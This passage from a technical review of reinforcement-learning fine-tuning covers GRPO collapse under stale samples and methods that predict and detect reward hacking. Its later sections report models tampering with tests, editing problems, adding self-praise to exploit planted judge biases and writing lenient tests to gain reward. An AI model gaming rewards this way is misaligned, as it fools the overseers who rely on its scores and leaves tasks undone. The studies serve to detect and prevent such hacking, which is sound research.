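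$$T < \frac{(R-a_0)^2}{8\,U^2\eta^2\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

This could explain why the run at $8 \times 10^{-8}$ was still stable at 3.5 times the Llama budget. Whether the guarantee covers that run depends on unknown constants. With $a_0 = 0$ and 95% confidence, the guarantee covers about 5,400 updates if $U$ equals the speed $v$ of the collapsing runs, but only 600 if $U$ is three times $v$, which is less than half of the actual run.

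A low gain alone does not quite satisfy the assumption. AdamW carries past noise forward in its running averages, so its updates can have a lasting direction even when the gradients do not. The theorem requires a limit on the total drift, but even a small average drift per update can add up over $1/\eta^2$ updates.

### The cosine between successive gradients

A developer could look for persistent drift by comparing each gradient $g_t$ with the one before:

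$$c_t = \frac{g_t \cdot g_{t-1}}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_{t-1}\|}.$$

The cosine between successive gradients is near 0 when they are unrelated. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) proposed it as an early indicator of collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With samples eight updates old, the cosine rose around update 180 and the reward collapsed around update 220. With samples 16 updates old, the cosine rose around update 80 and the reward collapsed around update 150. With fresh samples, the cosine stayed close to zero.

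Song and colleagues found much less warning near the stability limit. At learning rates of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and above, the cosine was high for much of each collapsing run. But for all three random seeds with $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-7}$, it fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse. Stable runs could also have a high cosine early on, while the reward was rising quickly. So neither a high cosine early in training nor a low one over hundreds of updates reliably shows whether a run will collapse.

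Gradient scale may explain the delay. When the expected gradient changes slowly, the cosine is approximately

$$c_t \approx \frac{q}{1+q},$$

where $q$ is the squared length of the expected gradient divided by the total variance of the noise. Parameters with large gradients dominate $q$, but AdamW rescales each parameter separately. Suppose a group of parameters contributes one millionth of the total noise variance, and its signal is ten times its own noise. If the other parameters have no signal, $q = 10^{-6} \times 10^2 = 10^{-4}$, so the cosine is about 0.0001. After rescaling, the same group moves at more than 99% of full speed. The policy could therefore drift steadily while the cosine stays close to zero.

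This is only a possible explanation, because the paper did not measure which parameters drifted. Applying the cosine to AdamW's updates instead of the raw gradients could test it. However, AdamW averages over past gradients, so its successive updates overlap even without drift, and the test would need to compare updates further apart.

The two papers' results also conflict on timing. In the Qwen3-1.7B runs, collapse came around updates 220, 150 and 130 at lags of 8, 16 and 32, although the learning rate was the same. Song and colleagues' second regularity would give the same time for all three. Accounting for the delay before stale answers appear in the log widens the gap. If the answers logged at update 130 came from a policy 32 updates older, that policy dates from update 98, compared with 212 at a lag of 8. The feedback model could explain why longer lags brought earlier collapse only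 if the runs were near the threshold. The smallest product of lag and learning rate in these runs was $8 \times 10^{-6}$, more than five times the Llama threshold for average lag, so this explanation would require a much higher threshold for Qwen3-1.7B.

### How precisely the sweeps fix the timing

The collapse times in the Llama table match exactly, partly because of the chosen learning rates. A failure can show up in the reward only at a synchronisation, so each recorded time is a multiple of $S$. Dividing $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ by any of the four learning rates gives a multiple of 32, so the recorded update is the same for all three intervals even if the policy failed somewhat earlier.

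Each result therefore gives a range for when the run failed. At $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$, the run with $S = 8$ failed after update 56 and by update 64, but the run with $S = 32$ could have failed at any point after update 32. The most precise comparison is at $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-7}$, where the run with $S = 32$ could have failed up to about 19% earlier than the one with $S = 16$. If a single budget applies to all the Llama runs, it lies between $2.88 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

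Another learning rate would test this better. At $7 \times 10^{-7}$, a budget in that range would run out between updates 41 and 46, so collapse should appear at update 48 for $S = 8$ and $S = 16$, and at update 64 for $S = 32$. Evaluating the current policy every few updates would avoid the problem.

At $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the first synchronised policy had already failed. All 32 updates used answers from the starting model, so drift that survives several synchronisations can't explain this failure. The run may simply have made too many large updates on one policy's samples.

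Most settings had only one random seed. The exceptions were the 3B runs at $S = 32$, which had three. At each of the four main learning rates, all three runs collapsed at the same time, and at the four lower rates, all three stayed stable for 500 updates. At this interval, at least, changing the seed did not shift the collapse by a whole synchronisation.

The definition of a stable run depends partly on the second regularity. Song and colleagues ended a run once it had clearly outlasted the time at which other runs with the same learning rate had collapsed, so a run that would have collapsed much later would count as stable. The 1,400-update runs make this unlikely for the 3B model at $S = 32$, but no runs at the shorter intervals were as long.

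The paper also measured neither $R$ nor the distance the parameters moved. The collapse time gives only the ratio $R/v$, which many pairs of values fit. If a quarter of the parameters drifted at a full speed of 1, then $v = 0.5$ and $R = 1.6 \times 10^{-5}$. If only 1% did, then $v = 0.1$ and $R = 3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. Saving the parameters at each synchronisation would show whether the distance grows linearly and whether runs with different $S$ fail at the same distance. The paper lists this among the remaining checks, along with comparing stale and fresh gradients at the same parameters to find the direction of the bias.

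The exact-match reward isolates the effect of stale samples, so the budget of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ does not predict when a learned reward would stop being valid.

### Much higher limits in other set-ups

In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school arithmetic with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. When the generation engine received new parameters every 64 updates, GRPO without correction for stale samples had an accuracy of 74% to 78% after 100 updates. The product $S\eta$ was $1.28 \times 10^{-4}$, 40 times the lowest value at which the Llama models collapsed. Some damage may take longer to appear, since a run of 300 updates peaked at 82% and ended at 72%.

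With an interval of 96 updates, accuracy peaked at 73% to 74%, then dropped sharply after update 80 and ended below 30% with all three data orders. The drop began before the first synchronisation, when the policy had trained only on the starting model's answers. By then, the KL divergence between the generating and training policies was growing towards 7 to 9 nats per token. These results agree with the idea that synchronising in time prevents collapse, but the numerical limit is very different.

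In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) used 1,024 updates per synchronisation and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The product of the two is about 320 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed. With the standard clip, Qwen2.5-Math-7B levelled off at a lower accuracy instead of collapsing. Its best average score on five mathematics tests was 41.8%, compared with 47.3% when the system synchronised every four updates.

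Batch size explains little of this difference. The feedback model predicts a limit proportional to the gradient noise, which falls as one over the square root of the batch size. Pan used 16 problems per update instead of 256, which would raise the limit by a factor of 4, and Tian and colleagues used 32, which would raise it by a factor of 2.8. Pan's answers were also much shorter, with a maximum of 512 tokens instead of 4,096, and the models and training problems differed.

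Another possible cause is that the clip has no effect. In verl, a widely used training framework, a developer can compute the importance ratio from the probabilities recorded during generation or have the training engine recompute them at the start of each update. Pan used recomputed probabilities and made one update per batch. Both probabilities in the ratio therefore came from the same parameters, so every ratio was exactly 1 and the clip never clipped any tokens, however old the samples were.

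Song and colleagues also used verl with one update per batch. Their formula divides by the generating policy's probability, but the paper does not specify which probabilities the software used. If the software recomputed them, the sweeps show how GRPO behaves without a working clip. Tian and colleagues used the recorded probabilities, which could explain why their runs levelled off instead of collapsing. A developer can check whether the clip is working from the share of clipped tokens, which should rise above zero as the samples get older.

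Even below the collapse limit, a run may learn less from stale samples than it would from fresh ones. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. In *BAPO* (2025), older samples led to more clipped tokens, a faster loss of variety in the answers and less stable training.

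### Correcting the importance weights

The simplest remedy is to choose $S$ and $\eta$ together. Song and colleagues recommend using a few short runs to find the limit for a given model and set-up, then testing the chosen settings for the full intended length. A developer who doubles the interval should roughly halve the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate requires no change to the algorithm but slows learning, so several papers propose ways to make older samples safe at the original rate.

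*Truncated importance sampling* applies the same capped token weights that help against rounding differences between the engines. Pan found that using it with a cap of 2 prevented the collapse at an interval of 96. Final accuracy was 76% to 79%, compared with 10% to 28% without the correction. Pan did not include a run with fresh samples, so it is unclear how much the old samples still reduced accuracy.

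Tian and colleagues loosened the clip to find which updates cause collapse, allowing ratios from 0 to 5 instead of 0.8 to 1.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then learned quickly from samples up to 1,024 updates old, but collapsed partway through training. Before the collapse, the average ratio fell sharply for tokens in answers with negative advantages, meaning training had made those answers very unlikely.

They then removed different parts of these answers. Removing only the tokens with ratios below 0.0001 did not prevent collapse, but removing the other tokens that came after the first such token did. These later tokens can have ordinary ratios, but they follow text the current policy would almost never write, and token-level ratios don't correct for that.

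The paper's method, Mu-GRPO, keeps the loose clip and discards any answer with a negative advantage that contains a token with a ratio below 0.0001. This removed 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model. Training needed four synchronisations in 4,096 updates instead of 1,024 synchronisations, and total time fell by a factor of about 1.5. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary GRPO on four of five models. Synchronisation still mattered, since a single interval of 4,096 updates lowered the average score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.0% to 45.7%.

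*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) proposes a related method, M2PO, which leaves out the tokens whose importance ratios add the most variance to a batch until a measure of that variance falls below a set threshold. M2PO therefore limits variance across the whole batch instead of applying the same limits to every token.

### Changing the gradient

Xu and colleagues' method, gradient alignment control (GAC), changes the gradient rather than the importance ratios. It compares each gradient with the previous one. If the cosine between them is at most 0.05 in size, the update goes ahead as usual. If it is between 0.05 and 0.3, GAC shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one. At a cosine of 0.2, for example, that part shrinks to a quarter of its original size. If the cosine is 0.3 or more, GAC skips the update.

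The table compares methods on models with 8 billion parameters. Each figure is the average accuracy over seven mathematics tests in Xu and colleagues' experiments, or over five in Tian and colleagues'. All runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

| Experiment | Method | Fresh or nearly fresh samples | Stale samples, plain GRPO | Stale samples, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lag of 16 | GAC | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |
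| The same | M2PO | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% |
| The same | BAPO, which adapts the clip | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| Tian and colleagues, interval of 1,024 | M2PO | 50.3% | 41.2% | 50.1% |
| The same | Mu-GRPO | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |

GAC recovered almost all the accuracy lost to stale samples and kept training stable at a lag of 32. The near-limit Llama runs would be a harder test, because their cosine stayed around 0.05 until shortly before the collapse, so GAC would have changed few updates before then. GAC's thresholds may also interfere with healthy training, since Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a cosine above 0.05 in absolute value on 17% of updates even with fresh samples.

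GAC's experiments show that reducing alignment helped in the settings tested, but its convergence theorem doesn't establish that alignment is harmful in itself. Xu and colleagues argue that alignment causes collapse by making the bias from stale samples grow. In the theorem, only the size of that bias worsens the bound, and a bias that points the same way as the true gradient improves it.

M2PO nearly matched fresh training in Tian and colleagues' experiments with samples up to 1,024 updates old, but lost four points in Xu and colleagues' experiments with a lag of only 16 updates. Both groups used the same training problems and learning rate, but Xu and colleagues used 256 problems per update instead of 32, sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, and started from different versions of the model. Neither paper tested which of these differences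 mattered. Tian and colleagues also report each run's best checkpoint, so their accuracy figures could hide a later decline.

Small mistakes in an experiment can distort comparisons between methods. In one of Pan's experiments, truncated importance sampling fell to almost zero reward, while a method that ignores the generating policy's probabilities reached 73% to 86%. The cause was a queue that reused the first batch for 33 updates. Once every update received a new batch, truncated importance sampling learned steadily and reached about 68% accuracy on separate problems, though the other method still did better, at 75% to 77%. In another comparison, most of the gap disappeared after Pan corrected a script that had given every run of truncated importance sampling the same data order.

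## Predicting when a policy will start to exploit its reward

When stale samples cause a collapse, researchers can use a budget of cumulative learning rate to predict when it will happen, without reading the policy's outputs. The timing is harder to predict when the reward is flawed, because it depends on when the policy finds the flaw and how fast training then spreads the exploit. Several groups have studied this by deliberately planting a flaw, so they know what to look for and can count the answers that exploit it at every step.

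### Traces of an exploit in the fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small coding task in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, depends on whether the solution is correct for the original problem. Since the policy can edit both files, it can pass by tampering with the test or the problem.

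Of eight off-the-shelf models trained with reinforcement learning on this task, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the flaw. The other six got better at the task itself.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed its test, including about 190 (1.2%) that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but the susceptible ones learned to exploit the flaw within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating on more than 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

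With the dataset fixed at 2,000 solutions, three small models generally began to cheat earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated on about 80% of problems at all three shares. The 5% dataset contained only 100 cheating examples, yet 190 had left the same model cheating on less than 20% of problems, so the proportion seems to matter more than the number.

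A developer can therefore reduce the risk by checking the fine-tuning data. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated throughout reinforcement learning and reached its highest true reward. This check requires a reliable way to tell whether each solution is right, but not how the wrong ones passed, so it could catch a flaw that nobody has identified. However, it can't rule out exploitation, since two models found the flaw without cheating examples. Models that do so may also find a different exploit. The fine-tuned 7B model almost always tampered with the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the problem.

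### Biases planted in a judge model

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge that grades answers against a rubric, or written list of criteria. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One gives a clean score, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen superficial feature. The policy trains on the sum, the proxy reward, so the difference between the proxy and clean rewards comes entirely from the planted bias.

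The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two tasks, general instructions (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench). Each of the four biases favoured a different feature, either certain words, a fixed format, a warm closing tone or self-praise. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of task and bias.

Wang and colleagues date the onset with two measures. The average gap between the proxy and clean rewards must reach a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. Because the bonus is always 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earned it. The feature must also appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the answers with the highest proxy rewards. For each of the 12 pairs of thresholds, Wang and colleagues smooth both measures over five steps and find the first step that meets both thresholds. The most frequent result is the onset, and the earliest and latest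 give a range. This definition dates the spread of the exploit, whether or not the clean reward falls.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
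| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tends to accompany good answers early in training. It divides the odds of finding the feature in an answer with a clean score above 0.5 by the odds of finding it in other answers. For example, if 20% of good answers and 30% of the others contain self-praise, the ratio is 0.25/0.43 = 0.58. Biases with lower ratios generally took longer to appear.

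This may be because a lower score on the clean judge offsets the bonus. If answers with the feature score 0.2 lower, the bonus of 0.5 leaves them a net advantage of only 0.3. If they scored more than 0.5 lower, training would initially suppress the feature.

The evidence is limited, however. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but with only six runs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong in either direction about 6% of the time. The ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy failed to exploit the other two biases because their features were too rare. They calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps of each run, so it can provide an early warning but not a forecast before training. For the earliest onset, the warning would have come eight steps ahead. A developer would also need to know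 the bias and have a clean score, so the ratio can't be used for a flaw nobody has identified.

After onset, the exploit spread quickly in five of the six runs. It spread slowly with the format bias, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. This was probably because the format was hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the starting model for each feature directly, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%.

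The damage also varied. On a separate test of following instructions, all three policies with a planted bias fell below the starting model's 31.7%, to between 23.7% and 27.3%. On health questions, the starting model scored 42.8%. The policy that learned self-praise fell to 36.1%, but the other two improved slightly, to 43.2% and 44.4%. A policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4%, so these two improved less than they could have.

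### Finding the onset in a training log

Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models could identify when exploitation began without access to the clean reward or a description of the bias. Their detector is an agent that reads prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores from the training log. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and searches the steps in between.

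With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, the agent's estimates of when exploitation began were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of these, but its estimate was still inside the wide range for that run. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by a total of 198 steps with the same model. A simpler monitor, which judged a few answers at each of 16 fixed steps, missed three of the six onsets. Giving this monitor the proxy scores didn't help.

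An agent of this kind could find an unidentified flaw, provided the flaw visibly changes the answers. Its explanations of exploitation were less reliable than its estimates of when exploitation began. In the health run with the warm-tone bias, it placed the onset within seven steps but attributed the exploitation to padding with commentary. The comparison covers only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also searched completed logs. A developer using it during a run wouldn't have the later answers, which make an exploit much easier to recognise.

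### Simulating a run before training

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict the onset before a run begins. If $H_t$ is the share of answers at step $t$ that exploit the flaw, their target is

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}.$$

If a run never reaches 50%, its last step is used as $t_{50}$. Repeated runs with the same settings can have very different onsets, so the prediction is a distribution of $t_{50}$ instead of one number.

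This onset comes later than the one Wang and colleagues define. If exploitation starts at a 1% share and its log-odds rise steadily, the share reaches 20% in about 70% of the time it takes to reach 50%.

The main experiments used 992 programming problems with a flaw that let the policy earn full reward by supplying its own lenient test. A detector labelled every answer correct, exploiting or other. A correct answer that also contained a lenient test counted as exploiting, so the policy can reach $t_{50}$ without a fall in true reward.

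The simulator contains no language model. For each problem $i$, it stores only the probabilities of the three labels, which it first estimates from 1,024 answers by the untrained policy. Let $z_{i,k}$ be the starting log-odds of label $k$ (correct or exploiting) against "other", and let $\Delta_{i,k}$ be the change due to training. Then

$$\frac{P_i(k)}{P_i(\text{other})} = e^{\,z_{i,k}+\Delta_{i,k}}.$$

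At each simulated step, the program takes the problems that the planned run would use at that point and draws the planned number of labels for each. It converts their rewards into advantages within each group, as GRPO does, and then updates every problem, including those outside the batch:

$$g_t = A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t, \qquad M_{t+1} = m\,M_t + (1-m)\,g_t, \qquad \Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \rho_t M_{t+1}.$$

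Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $m$ controls how much each update carries over from earlier ones, and $\rho_t$ follows the planned learning rate. The term $A_t$ strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the batch's advantages and on learned coefficients that measure how much rewarding a label on one problem changes the labels on another.

A full table of these influences would need almost four million coefficients for each of $A_t$ and $b_t$. The simulator instead gives each combination of problem and label two short lists of numbers, one for the influence it sends and one for the influence it receives. The product of a sender's list and a receiver's list gives the coefficient. Deng and colleagues fit all these numbers to a few real *reference runs* by maximizing the probability of the observed labels. They can then simulate new settings many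 times to get a distribution of onsets.

### How good the forecasts were

The main test used ten runs with Qwen3-0.6B as reference runs. The simulator then predicted runs with Qwen3-4B under eight combinations of learning rate, problem order and number of answers per problem. Deng and colleagues ran each combination ten times and repeatedly split the results in half, using one half to score the predictions and the other as a competing forecast.

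| Forecast | Average error in median onset | Loss for an early onset | Rank correlation across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real runs with the same settings | 23.5% | 0.083 | 0.67 |
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.079 | 0.85 |

The simulator had half the error of five real runs, but the comparison favours it. The rival forecast compares two medians of five runs, both noisy, while the simulator's median comes from 100 simulated runs. Even a perfect forecast of the true median would have an error only about 30% below that of the real runs, so the simulator's larger improvement may be partly luck. At the lowest learning rate, both forecasts had an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached 50% and every onset was set to the last step. Leaving out this case raises the average errors to 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

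The early-onset loss scores forecasts of the step by which 20% of runs have reached $t_{50}$, and penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. A developer choosing a safe time to stop would care more about this step than about the median. On this loss, the simulator was hardly better than the real runs.

### Why the initial exploitation rate can mislead

Deng and colleagues found that a policy that exploits the flaw more often before training doesn't necessarily reach $t_{50}$ sooner. Log-odds help to explain this. To reach 50%, the log-odds of exploitation must rise by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ from a starting rate of 1% and by $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ from a rate of 0.1%. The policy that starts at 0.1% therefore reaches 50% at about the same time as the other if its log-odds grow 1.5 times as fast.

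Correct answers also compete with the exploit for probability. Suppose that 10% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct, 1% exploit the flaw and 89% do neither. If training raises the log-odds of correct answers against those that do neither by 2, the log-odds of exploiting answers against the same group must rise by 5.1 instead of 4.6 for exploits to reach 50% of all answers.

Exploitation tended to start earlier when the policy sampled more answers per problem. An exploit with a 1% chance per answer appears in 15% of groups of 16 answers and 47% of groups of 64, so larger groups give training more chances to reinforce it. Exploitation also started earlier when training began with the easiest problems than under many other orderings, perhaps because the hard problems later in the run produced few correct answers to compete with the exploit.

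Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders from a set they had designed by hand to delay exploitation. In real training, the average onset of exploitation was 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and accuracy before the onset was slightly higher. They didn't report real runs for the designs they left out, so the designs themselves may have contributed as much to the improvement as the simulator did.

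The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. The initial estimate also requires about a million answers from the larger model, roughly as many as 20 ordinary training runs produce. Generating answers takes less compute than training on them, but the paper gives no figure for this step. The method therefore saves compute only when a developer compares many settings.

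The simulator also needs reference runs on the same problems and a detector for the exploit. It can't predict the exploitation of an unidentified flaw, because the detector would mislabel the answers that exploit it. Hwang and colleagues' lock-in law for majority votes has a similar limit, since it needs a list of the possible answers. The simulator is most useful after a first run has revealed a flaw that the developer can detect but can't easily fix.

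### A monitor that corrects the run

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, adjust training when the reward starts to favour one kind of quality over the others. Their preference model compares answers along several learned dimensions (three in the main experiments). They normalise the advantages separately for each dimension before adding them, so a dimension can't dominate just because its scores are larger.

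The monitor tracks how much each dimension contributes to the differences between answers. Let $\alpha_l^{(t)}$ be dimension $l$'s share of the total score variance at step $t$. Drift is the KL divergence of these shares from their starting values:

$$D(t) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(t)}\ln\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

The drift $D(t)$ compares three variance shares and is unrelated to the policy's KL divergence from the reference. The controller acts when $D(t)$ exceeds 0.2. If the shares start out equal, this happens when one dimension's share reaches about 65% and the other two split the rest evenly. The controller then multiplies each dimension's weight by $(\alpha_l^{(0)}/\alpha_l^{(t)})^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and rescales the multipliers to average 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and shares of 65%, 17.5% and 17.5%, the multipliers are 0.36, 1.32 and 1.32.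 The controller also increases the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Both changes gradually fade when drift falls below the threshold.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five epochs with and without the controller. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers over a fixed set of comparison answers, corrected for length. This win rate rose and then fell without the controller, but stayed within about half a point of its peak with it.

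| Size of preference model | Controller's advantage after 3 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 3.95 points | 10.91 points |
| 8 billion parameters | 3.67 points | 8.65 points |

The drift figures don't fully explain these results. After three epochs without the controller, drift was only 0.18 with the smaller preference model and 0.11 with the larger one. Both values are below the threshold, yet the controller had already made a difference. Drift may have crossed the threshold earlier and then fallen, but the final values don't show when the controller acted.

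The controller needs a preference model with several meaningful dimensions and a starting profile from a healthy policy. Nobody has to identify the flaw in advance, but the controller can respond only if exploitation changes the balance between dimensions. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that it can't protect a quality that the preference model doesn't represent. The controller could also miss a complete collapse. If the policy gave the same answer every time, every dimension would have zero variance, and the method would set all the shares equal. If the shares had started out nearly equal, drift would be close to zero.

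### A drift towards never answering

In one case, a simple property of the starting model gives a warning before training. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, study a scoring rule meant to discourage made-up answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $\lambda$, and declining to answer earns 0. If the model is right with probability $q$, answering earns

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

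on average, so it should answer whenever $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 4.5$, the threshold is 82%.

Suppose the starting model answers almost everything and is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the other half. The ideal policy would answer only the first half and earn 0.225 per question on average. Answering everything loses $D = 1.475$ per question, so training makes answering less likely. If the model decides whether to answer in much the same way for every question, it stops answering the easy ones too.

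The simplest version has one log-odds of answering, $v$, for all questions. With $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ as the probability of answering and $v_0$ as the starting value of $v$, training follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\big[-D - \beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both the reward term and the KL penalty term of the gradient, so both shrink as the model stops answering. With $\beta = 0.01$, the two terms balance only once $v$ has fallen by $D/\beta$, or 147.5, so the penalty can't prevent the collapse. Once $p$ is small, it falls approximately as $1/(Dt)$, so the average reward is about $-1/t$. The reward curve rises steadily towards zero and looks like that of a successful run. Che and colleagues prove a similar law for a more complex model, under conditions that a developer can check in the training log.

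A policy is at risk of collapse when its average accuracy on the training questions is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Collapse also requires that the policy can decline to answer during training and that it decides whether to answer through a mechanism shared across questions. If each question had its own log-odds of being answered, the policy would learn to answer only the right ones.

Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions that met the accuracy condition. They evaluated it on 500 separate questions that it could nearly always answer. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In control runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000, so the losses on hard questions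 had stopped the model from answering easy ones.

The collapse may not be permanent. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, the probability also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered to a median of 1.0, though the average was only 0.65.

GRPO's group normalisation also changes the rule when answers become rare. If only one of $G$ samples gives an answer, that sample's advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ if the answer is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The policy then learns to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if the chosen penalty sets the threshold at 82% confidence.

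As a remedy, Che and colleagues require the model to give both an answer and a confidence estimate during training, and withhold low-confidence answers only when the model is in use. In three runs with the smaller model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

A developer can check the accuracy condition with a sample of graded answers, without first finding an exploit. But the condition identifies only one kind of failure. All the language-model tests also used mixtures that met the condition, so they don't show how reliable the threshold is for mixtures close to it.
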